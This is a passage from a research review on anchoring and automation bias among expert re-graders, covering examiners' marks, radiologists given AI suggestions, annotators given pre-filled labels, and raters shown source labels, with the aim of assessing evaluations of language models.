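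Examiners' marks can become more accurate even if they learn nothing from the comments, because simply averaging two imperfect marks improves accuracy. Vidal Rodeiro's English data allow a rough test of whether the comments helped. The senior examiners' marks correlated with the assistant examiners' independent marks at 0.68 on cleaned scripts and 0.74 on annotated ones. A weighted average of the original mark and the senior examiner's independent mark, with a weight of 0.67 on the original, should correlate with the assistants' marks at about 0.75. The marks on annotated scripts were no better than this average, so the test shows no sign that the senior examiners learned anything from the comments. With four examiners, though, it could easily miss a modest benefit.

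### Separating the marks from the comments

Murphy, Vidal Rodeiro and Fearnley all removed marks and comments together, so their figures cannot separate the effects of the two. An experiment could do so by using four versions of each script: one with neither, one with marks only, one with comments only and one with both. If examiners learn from the comments, seeing the comments alone should bring their marks closer to a reliable standard, such as the average mark from many blinded examiners. If they just follow the first mark, seeing the marks alone should produce most of the agreement between first and second marks. The comments would have to identify particular strengths or errors, since a remark such as "weak answer" gives away the mark.

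Researchers could also raise the visible mark on some scripts and lower it on others, at random, while leaving the comments unchanged. An examiner whose own marks rise and fall with these uninformative changes is being swayed by them. The trial of conflicting skin diagnoses came close to this design, but it used real diagnoses, which may have drawn attention to real features of the slides.

A third test would check which answers the visible marks affect most. *Examiners annotations practice and purpose* describes the psychologist Donald Laming's view that earlier annotations sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. If he was right, the effect should be largest for answers where more than one mark is defensible. If comments mainly reveal oversights, it should be largest where the second examiner would otherwise have misread or missed something.

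*A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, provides a way to sort answers into these groups. Each examiner marked 50 cleaned scripts and reviewed 50 annotated ones, with the two sets swapped for half of the examiners. The examiners then met to discuss answers that had received conflicting marks. For most of the difficult English answers, they were unsure what the mark scheme required, while in biology they usually had trouble working out what the candidate meant. Oversights caused some disagreements, but for most of these answers there was no clear mistake that an earlier comment could have pointed out.

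## Do experts follow a machine's verdict and its stated confidence?

When an expert copies the first rater's verdict, the rater's measured error rate falls. Copying a machine's verdict can move that rate either way. Suppose a blinded panel disagrees with the rater on a share $m$ of outputs, and the machine disagrees with her on a share $D$. If experts who see the machine's verdict copy it on a share $a$ of outputs, the panel reports

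$$m_a = (1-a)m + aD$$

With $m$ at 20% and $a$ at 0.3, a machine that disagrees with the rater on 30% of outputs ($D$ = 30%) raises the reported rate to 23%. A machine that disagrees with her on only 10%, perhaps because both are misled by the same confident prose, lowers it to 17%. If the panel is checking the machine itself, $D$ is zero, and copying always makes the machine look better than it is.

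### Planted errors in mammogram readings

To test how often radiologists copy a machine, several teams have given them deliberately wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very likely cancer). The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes and experience below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

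| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Mean experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Copying share, if both sets of images were equally hard | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The last row follows from the copying model. A radiologist who would be right on a share $q$ of mammograms without help is right on $a + (1-a)q$ of them when the suggestions are right and on $(1-a)q$ when the suggestions are wrong, a difference of $a$.

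However, the study had no unaided arm, as its researchers acknowledged, so nobody knows how well the radiologists would have classified the 12 mammograms on their own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes accuracy as falling from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Those two figures come from different mammograms, and differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. If very experienced radiologists would have classified only half of the 12 correctly on their own, a copying share of 0.09 would be enough to lower their accuracy to 45.5%. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, particularly for the inexperienced group, but the table's copying shares are estimates rather than measurements.

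Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The first objection matters less for re-grading, because in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the raters whose verdicts a panel might see were wrong more often than these suggestions.

In a related experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, 92 radiologists each classified both breasts on 15 mammograms and could press a button to see the AI's suggestions. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. The radiologists' diagnoses tended to follow the suggestions, whether right or wrong. Every group could open the suggestions, so this experiment had no unaided arm either. Readings in which a radiologist left the suggestion closed are a poor substitute for one, because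 radiologists may have skipped it mostly when they found the image easy.

A study of trainees controlled better for case difficulty. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented patients. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a fitting estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw one of the two at random. Both versions describe the same patient, so the difference in accuracy between them gives the copying share directly, even without an unaided arm.

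Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was fitting and 45.3% when it was misleading, a copying share of 0.32. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, a share of about 0.01. With only 75 answers in each condition, the study could easily have missed a true share of 0.1 among the advanced residents.

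These advanced residents had far less experience than the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested, who had a decade of practice, yet the residents seem to have resisted the machine's suggestions better. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A written report already states what the image contains, so a well-trained resident only has to know what the findings mean. Someone reading a mammogram also has to find the abnormality and judge its appearance, so a suggestion has more opportunity to influence the reader's judgment.

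### What happens when experts also read without the machine?

Unlike the mammogram experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included unaided readings. Nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), once with AI markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues counted how often the radiologists rated these spots as certainly not aneurysms.

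| Rated "certainly not present" | Without AI | With the false marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced readers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced readers | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

None of these ratings changed among the very experienced readers, and their full set of ratings showed no significant change either. But three readers and 30 ratings are too few to rule out a modest effect. Most of the other readers' ratings that rose had been "certainly not present" without the AI, so being sure beforehand did not stop them from changing their ratings. The markings also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it.

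All the planted errors in that study were false alarms, but for a re-grading panel, errors that the machine misses are more worrying. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 screening cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, a copying share of $1 - 39/71$, or about 0.45. Their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

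False alarms did not mislead the same readers. In the 14 cases where the AI had wrongly marked normal tissue, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. This is odd, because a wrong marking should, if anything, make a reader more suspicious. Perhaps the readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, which would raise the number of healthy women they cleared and lower the number of cancers they found, whatever the AI had marked. The figures for these two groups of cases cannot exclude this, because all the readings with AI came second.

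A larger study found a similar pattern and has the same weakness. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three breast radiologists with more than five years of experience, two of whom co-wrote the study, read the mammograms in pairs and discussed suspicious cases. Six weeks later they repeated the readings with an AI system's scores and markings.

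| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 67% | 86% | 96% |

On both measures, the radiologists ended up between their own earlier performance and the machine's. They withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. About two thirds of the withdrawals were correct, but the other third were for women who had cancer. Nearly all the withdrawals involved findings the radiologists had rated only mildly suspicious, so the machine's verdict influenced them most where they were already in doubt.

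A screening programme might accept a few more missed cancers in return for far fewer false alarms. But a panel that measures a rater's false positives cannot accept more missed errors, because its task is to find wrong outputs that someone else accepted.

In these studies, experienced readers resisted false alarms better than false reassurance. One reason may be that an expert can check a marked spot and recognise, for example, a harmless loop in an artery. When the machine marks nothing, the expert can check its result only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without the machine. Similarly, when an automatic judge finds no errors in a long answer, a re-grader can check that verdict only by reading the whole answer just as carefully.

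### Do experts ever ignore a machine that is right?

Experts do follow a machine's verdict, sometimes with worse results. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used data from 50,000 women at two NHS centres to test what would happen if an AI system replaced the second reader. When 22 human readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it, they overruled many of the AI's wrong recalls, but also some recalls of women whose cancers were found later, between screens or at the next round.

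Doctors were also little influenced by a model in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half could consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. If the physicians had repeated the model's answers on half of the material, they should have gained about nine points, which is just outside the trial's 95% interval (a loss of 4 to a gain of 8). However, they had to question the model themselves, and might have followed a finished verdict more often if it had been on the screen from the start.

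Teaching experts about AI does not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the limitations of medical AI before they began, but it did little to reduce the influence of the AI's suggestions.

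### Pre-filled labels on text

People who label text for research often start from labels a model has already filled in. Their task is closer to re-grading than reading a mammogram is, because the material is prose and the right answer is often debatable.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied four policy experts who assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. For four of the interviews, one expert worked from the text alone, and another received GPT-4's topics with instructions to check and correct them. Each expert did one interview with GPT-4's topics and one without. Choi and colleagues then scored the model against the experts' labels, which they treated as the truth. Precision is the share of the model's topics that the expert also assigned, and recall is the share of the expert's topics that the model also assigned.

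| Interview | Precision, expert alone | Precision, expert saw the model's topics | Copying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.4% | 84.9% | 0.78 |
| Second | 48.1% | 68.2% | 0.39 |
| Third | 27.9% | 61.5% | 0.47 |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 71.1% | 0.09 |
| Average | 44.0% | 71.4% | 0.49 |

The copying shares assume that an expert either accepts the model's topics for a paragraph unchanged or ignores them. With a copying share of $a$, precision rises from $p$ to $a + (1-a)p$, and solving for $a$ gives the last column. Average recall rose from 57.7% to 79.5%, which gives a share of 0.52 by the same method, so the experts seem to have accepted the model's labels for about half of the material. The shares for single interviews are much less reliable, because a different expert labelled each interview in each condition and some of the variation must come from differences between experts.

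The same model therefore looks mediocre or fairly good depending on whether the experts who judged it had seen its answers first. The study cannot show which labels were better. Experts with suggestions worked at 225 words a minute, compared with 96 for those without, which may be because they thought less about each label or only because they had less to type.

An earlier stage of the study gives reason to suspect that they lost something. The four experts first drew up a list of topics. The two who worked alone produced 27 topics between them, and the two who started from the model's list produced 12, mostly by merging or deleting the model's suggestions. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that the model had missed, such as policing and surveillance. These came from the experts who had worked alone. A panel that starts from a model's list of possible faults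 could overlook a kind of fault in the same way, however carefully it checks each item.

*A majority vote does not remove bias from suggestions.* In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, five crowdworkers labelled each of several hundred quotations from community conversations, and a label counted as the truth if at least three of them chose it. Workers who saw a model's suggestions adopted them often enough to change the final labels significantly, and the model scored significantly better against those labels. All five workers on a quotation saw the same suggestion, so the vote could not cancel its influence. The suggestions made most groups of workers more confident in their answers but saved no time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

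Suggestions can improve labels if they are good enough. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had students classify tweets about government measures. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71% of the test tweets, and students with suggestions from a fixed model matched them on 91%. Agreement among the students, measured by a version of kappa for several graders, rose from 0.48 to 0.78.

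But the test used tweets from the 200 on which the model had been trained. Its suggestions were 97% correct for these tweets, but only 68% correct for tweets it had not seen in training. The students' 91% accuracy implies that they copied about 77% of the suggestions, since $0.77 \times 97\% + 0.23 \times 71\%$ is 91%. If they copied as often on new tweets, they would have been right on $0.77 \times 68\% + 0.23 \times 71\%$ of them, or about 69%, slightly less than the 71% they achieved without suggestions. They might have noticed the poorer suggestions and copied less, but a test on a model's training items is still weak evidence of how its suggestions affect the labelling of other items.

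### Can the influence last after the suggestions stop?

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) followed five experts in medicine and four in teaching over time as they marked the steps of reasoning in students' texts. Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts received suggestions from a model of modest accuracy, and the others received none. The researchers measured how closely each group agreed with the model, using a coefficient similar to kappa.

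| Extra agreement with the model in the group with suggestions | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestions | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| While receiving the shared model's suggestions | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| First round after they stopped | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Last round without suggestions | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In both fields, the experts' labels drifted towards the model's. In teaching, the drift disappeared when the suggestions were removed, but in medicine about half of it remained. The remaining difference of 0.07 could easily reflect one person's habits, since one group had three medical experts and the other had two. If the difference is real, though, hiding a machine's verdicts from an expert who has seen them for a month does not fully blind her to them.

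Schulz and colleagues considered the bias from the model's suggestions negligible. Their best argument is that experts who saw suggestions agreed with experts who didn't about as well as the latter agreed with one another. If the suggestions had changed the labels much, agreement between the groups should have dropped. However, the model had been trained on labels that these same experts had agreed on earlier, so following it mostly meant following their own past majority, which the experts without suggestions were likely to do anyway. A model whose labels differed systematically from the panel's would be a harder test.

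### What if disagreeing takes more work?

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to type in the correct figure. As the researchers had predicted, people who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more incorrect ones.

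They also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra step is still a problem for error counts, because two panels with equally accurate labels could report different error rates for the same rater if only one panel had to fill in a text box. The effect on experts may be smaller, since crowdworkers on a fixed fee have more reason to save time.

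Workers with favourable views of AI missed more of its errors than sceptical workers did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. That makes it less likely that the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed the later suggestions mainly because the first ten were correct, though three examples may be too few to build trust.

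Workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that were wrong because of a rule about what counts as an emission. They could find a mistyped digit by looking at the table, but they had to understand the rule to find the other errors. Experts should do better on those errors, which is the main reason to hire them, but only if they work through the rule instead of accepting the machine's verdict.

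### Does a stated confidence help?

Dratsch has suggested, in an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. In principle this should help, because experts can see which verdicts deserve less weight.

Suppose an expert thinks an answer is 70% likely to be wrong, and a machine that is right 80% of the time calls it correct. If she weighs this verdict as she would a rater's approval, her estimate that the answer is wrong falls to 37%, so she accepts it. Now suppose the machine also states its confidence, and its 80% accuracy is an average of verdicts that are right 95% of the time and verdicts that are right 65% of the time.

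| Machine's verdict: "correct" | Chance that the answer is wrong | Expert's best label |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown (80% accurate on average) | 37% | Correct |
| 95% confident | 11% | Correct |
| 65% confident | 56% | Wrong |

The stated confidence helps an expert avoid following a weak verdict only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts marked 95% are right 95% of the time. If they are right only 65% of the time, the inflated figure leads her to accept answers she should have rejected.

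Even a calibrated confidence figure causes trouble on a re-grading panel, because an expert who weighs the evidence sensibly will almost never overturn a verdict marked 95% confident. The panel is then least likely to find the machine's confident errors, which researchers most need to know about.

Of these experiments, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study came closest to displaying a machine's confidence, because it gave residents a cancer risk as a percentage. A risk of 95% or 5% is a confident verdict, while a risk of 50% is hardly a verdict. The misleading estimates differed from the fitting ones by at least 33 percentage points. Residents rated their trust in the estimates from 1 to 5. The advanced group's median rating was 5 for the fitting estimates and 1 for the misleading ones, compared with 4 and 3 in the early-stage group. The less experienced residents therefore had some sense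 that the misleading estimates were wrong, but not enough to disregard them.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read 112 mammogram examinations. Four weeks later, they reread them while able to see their own first answers and an AI system's level of suspicion, which expressed its certainty in steps. They judged each breast separately, which made 2,230 readings.

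| AI's level of suspicion | Readings | Category changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,460 | 5.4% | 12 | 67 |
| Low | 70 | 8.6% | | |
| Medium | 370 | 17.6% | 49 | 16 |
| High | 330 | 20.0% | 63 | 3 |

Residents changed their category slightly more often when the machine's suspicion rating was high than when it was medium, and almost always in the machine's direction. They may have been responding to its confidence, but the breasts it rated highly suspicious probably also had more visible abnormalities, and some residents might have made the same changes on a second look without AI. Isolating the effect of confidence would require showing the same verdict on the same item with different confidence figures, which none of these radiology experiments did. The experiments also didn't involve experts re-grading a rater's verdicts on a language model's answers, so any estimate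 for such a panel is an extrapolation.

A low confidence score might also reassure readers. One normal mammogram in the Nottingham experiment carried three AI markings, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it. This is a single image, but it suggests that a false alarm with a modest score could reduce recalls instead of increasing them.

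### More confident, but no more accurate

Residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study changed their confidence more often than their diagnosis. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. In another 14.6%, they kept the category and changed only their confidence in it, and for 83% of those changes they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their first judgement.

The share of readings in which the residents had high confidence, 4 or 5 out of 5, rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Their exact agreement with two expert radiologists barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. But they identified 82.3% of the breasts that the experts placed at the level where doctors consider a biopsy, up from 72.0%. Of the categories they changed, 61% moved closer to the experts' and 37% further away.

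Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the images twice, as no one reread them without the AI. Still, as with the skin biopsies, confidence may partly reflect what the experts were shown. A panel that keeps only confident labels may therefore favour those that match the machine's verdicts. It could then appear to confirm those verdicts even if no expert had changed a label.

### Evidence beside the verdict

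The screen could show what the verdict is based on instead of a number. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared three groups of radiologists. The first saw only the AI's suggested category, the second could also open a heat map of suspicious areas, and the third could open both the heat map and a list of the case's features. All three groups were about equally likely to follow wrong suggestions.

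Their heat maps may not have been a fair test of evidence. A senior radiologist had drawn them by hand around the areas most likely to look abnormal, so they did not show why a suggestion was wrong. The researchers also say that explanations can backfire when a busy reader picks out whatever supports the answer she already prefers, or takes the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is sound.

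Every radiologist in that experiment could also see the verdict, which is probably the more important limitation. An expert who sees only a passage from a source document, with no statement of whether it supports or contradicts the answer, has to decide that for herself. She has no verdict to copy, though she may still be misled if the machine picked an unrepresentative passage.

When the residents changed a category, they said in 37% of cases that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in 32% that they had trusted it over their own judgement. Anyone can check an overlooked finding against the image afterwards, but a change made on trust depends only on the machine's verdict. A panel could avoid changes made on trust and still use the AI to find what its members had missed.

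### Language models that see an earlier grade

Researchers increasingly use language models as graders, and a model's prompt can include an earlier grade, just as an expert's screen can. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether numbers and opinions in a prompt shift a model's answers to estimation questions. GPT-4, now an old model, had an average anchoring index of 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study. Irrelevant hints had no consistent effect, but the models stayed close to predictions in the prompt, and the paper concludes that expert opinion easily influences them.

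The index of 0.45 does not carry over to grading an answer, which is a different task from estimating a quantity. But there is reason to expect an earlier grade to have some effect, because it is more like an expert's opinion than an irrelevant number.

The influence of an earlier grade is also much easier to measure in a model than in a person. Kim and colleagues had to wait four weeks before their radiologists could read the same scans again. A language model that starts each time from an empty conversation has no memory of its last attempt, so researchers can have it grade the same output with no earlier grade, with a favourable one and with an unfavourable one, without waiting between attempts. Any difference beyond the model's ordinary variation between runs comes from the grade in the prompt. Repeating this for each system under study would also show whether earlier grades are copied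 more for some systems than for others, which distorts comparisons between systems the most.

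## Do graders score an answer differently when they know which system wrote it?

Knowing which model wrote an answer can affect an expert's grade if she expects that model to be good or bad, even if she hasn't seen anyone else's judgement of the answer. Giving that expectation some weight can be reasonable, as it can with a rater's verdict. But a re-grading panel has to find out how often each model is wrong, and if experts settle doubtful cases by reputation, their grades will partly reflect the model's reputation.

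### The same text under different labels

Researchers isolate the effect of a source label by showing the same text to different people with a true label, a false label or no label. With enough people, any difference between the groups must come from the label. A study that only compares AI answers labelled "AI" with human answers labelled "human" cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the writing quality.

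In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) used this design with crowdworkers, who chose the better of two texts, one by a person and one by a language model. The texts were reworded encyclopaedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The workers made 16,200 choices, typically in three or four minutes each. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They asked 556 people to compare passages from the book with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles and choose the passage that matched the style better. The table shows how often people in each experiment chose the AI text.

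| Task | True labels | No labels | Swapped labels | Swing from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35.2% | 51.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries | 39.2% | 55.0% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 51.1% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |
| Literary style | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

Zhu and colleagues report a preference of over 30% for text labelled "human", which appears to be a relative increase. In the rewording task, for example, the human text's share rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with true labels, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third.

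The copying model also applies to labels. Suppose people pick the text labelled "human" on some share of choices and otherwise choose as they would without labels. The swing then equals that share. On this model, about a third of the crowdworkers' choices followed the label, compared with about one in seven in the literary experiment. The model fits the literary results almost exactly, predicting 47.7% and 61.4%. It fits the summaries less well, with predictions almost five points too low for both labelled figures.

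Neither experiment isolates the effect of the words "human" and "AI". Haverals and Martin's labels also named Queneau and GPT-4, so some people may have deferred to a famous author. The researchers tested more neutral labels only on language models. Zhu and colleagues asked the workers who saw no labels to guess which text a human had written before choosing the better one. The guesses were right only about half the time, but they were related to the workers' preferences, so even this group had beliefs about the source.

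Labels may matter less when people can check an answer against a rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version under true labels, but 6 of 33 did when it had the human label. That is a swing of about −20 points, and its 95% interval, roughly −42 to +1, excludes the average swing of +13.7. However, this was one of 30 exercises, each with about 30 people per condition, so a few were bound to look unusual. The share choosing GPT-4's version also fell in the science fiction exercise, from 61.3% to 54.5%, although that exercise had no rule to check.

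### Do people read less critically under a human label?

Of these experiments, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to a panel that looks for errors, because some of its texts contained planted faults. In the study, 505 people rated how logical 32 comments on news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw the same label on every comment, or no label. The comments were the same in every condition.

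| Label | Mean rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The label made little difference to the ratings of sound comments, but when the reasoning was bad, the human label made people nearly a full point more lenient. People who saw the two labels that drew the most lenient ratings also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully.

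The group that saw no label gave ratings close to those of the group that saw the AI label. This is puzzling, because most people would assume that a person wrote a comment on a news article, so the unlabelled group should have been as lenient as the group that saw the human label. Perhaps an explicit label reassures people more than their own assumption does, but the experiment did not test this.

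*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied reading more directly, by tracking the eyes of 40 people without medical training as they read answers to health questions. They also rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5. They looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI". Their trust averaged 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. The real source made a larger difference in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and health professionals' answers 3.62.

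*Human or machine?*, an experiment on translations, found a larger gap in scores, 12.35 out of 15 under an AI label and 13.67 under a human one. Participants also made more revisions to the texts with the AI label, an average of 7.48 compared with 6.35. They may have read these texts more closely and found more faults, or expected faults and changed things that were already acceptable.

The label affects ratings of some qualities more than others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as more reliable and more empathic when it was labelled as human rather than AI, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations respectively. The label did not affect ratings of comprehensibility, which readers can judge directly from the text. A "human + AI" label lowered the reliability and empathy ratings about as much as "AI" alone, whereas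 in Nahar and colleagues' experiment "human with AI assistance" had the same effect as "human".

Other experiments have found no significant effect of AI labels on credibility or quality, according to the review of earlier work in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). One reason may be that most samples consist of volunteers for online studies, and other groups may react differently.

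*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) also provides weaker evidence than it first appears to. The researchers wrote advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum. Each of 285 people saw true labels, false labels or no labels, and rated the advice on ten qualities. Compared with no label, a false label raised ratings of the AI-style advice by 0.42 standard deviations on two of the ten qualities, overall quality and how well the advice fitted the person's situation.

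But true labels also raised the rating for fit, by 0.40, so any label seems to have helped on that measure, whether or not it was accurate. Only the result for overall quality suggests an advantage from hiding the AI source, and with ten outcomes, one such result could be chance.

### Are experts affected too?

None of these experiments tested experts grading work in their own field. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings by physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the first stage, the physicians asked three AI systems their own clinical questions and rated the answers, knowing which system wrote each one. In the second, they rated answers without knowing the source. The median rating was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages, and the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.90).

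This result doesn't show whether knowing the source affects experts' scores, because much more than the blinding changed between the stages. In the first stage, the physicians questioned the systems themselves, asking up to ten questions per case. In the second, they asked new questions and researchers obtained the answers for them. People may be more satisfied with answers they have steered, and in the first stage that could have cancelled out a distrust of AI. The blinding was also partial, because the physicians knew that only one of the four answers to each question came from a person and could assume that any given answer was probably from an AI system.

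The study was also small. Only five physicians took part, and they gave 75 ratings of AI answers in each stage. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of about half a point (0.522) if ratings had a standard deviation of 1. The gap between labels in the eye-tracking experiment was only 0.13 of a point. To detect a gap that small with 80% power, assuming the standard deviation of about 0.63 found there, an experiment would need

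$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.63}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 370$$

independent ratings in each condition. Seventy-five ratings from five people are worth fewer than 75 independent ones, because each person tends to be generally strict or lenient.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) kept the material the same in a much larger experiment, *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower under the AI label, which is about half as much as they marked down inaccurate advice.

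The less specialised physicians rated advice 0.22 points lower under the AI label, but this effect was not significant. It differs from the estimate for the more specialised group by 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.22. That difference could be chance, so it is not good evidence that expertise makes people more sensitive to the label.

The label changed how radiologists rated the advice but did not significantly change their diagnoses. Which result applies to a re-grading panel depends on the panel's task. Scoring an answer's quality from 1 to 5 is similar to rating the advice. Working out the right answer first and then checking whether the output matches it is closer to making a diagnosis. The second task may therefore be safer, although both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it had.

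The same team did not find the penalty again in a later experiment with 222 physicians, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but the estimated difference was 0.03 on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.19 to 0.25), and neither radiologists nor the other physicians showed a significant effect. All the advice in this experiment was correct, which may have left less room for distrust. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the two studies. The AI label did raise the radiologists' confidence, by 0.32 points.

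Even without labels, experts' scores can also differ greatly between answers they believe a person wrote and answers they believe AI wrote. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to rate answers from a newspaper advice column and answers by GPT-4, and to guess the source of each. They rated the scientific quality of answers they attributed to an expert at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for answers they attributed to AI. Yet their guesses were right 45% of the time, and GPT-4's answers scored slightly higher than the column's.

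The belief may not have lowered the score, because a clinician who disliked an answer may have then concluded that AI wrote it. Only random labels could rule that out. The gap is still a reason not to assume that professional training keeps graders' expectations from affecting their scores, particularly since Gaube and colleagues found an effect with random labels in 2021.

### Do the names of particular models matter?

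Re-graders of model outputs usually know that every answer came from an AI system. If this makes them a little harsher on all of them, the comparison between two models may not suffer. Suppose that knowing the source changes the average score of model A by $\delta_A$ and that of model B by $\delta_B$. The measured gap is then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\delta_B - \delta_A)$$

A general distrust of AI cancels out if it affects both models equally. A preference for one model's name does not.

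There is little direct evidence on how human graders react to model names. Zhu and colleagues used texts from ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, but their AI label was only "AI Generated". Haverals and Martin named GPT-4, but always opposite a human author. Gaube and colleagues compared "AI" only with a human radiologist. None of these studies compared one model's name with another's. A simple test would be to put different models' names at random on one model's outputs and have experts grade them.

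A model's name could also distort the rater's measured error rate. Suppose experts mark 40 of a model's outputs as wrong, and the rater had accepted 20 of them. Her false positive rate is 50%. If the experts distrust the model and also reject six borderline outputs that she had accepted, the rate rises to 26/46, or 57%, even though her verdicts and the outputs are the same.

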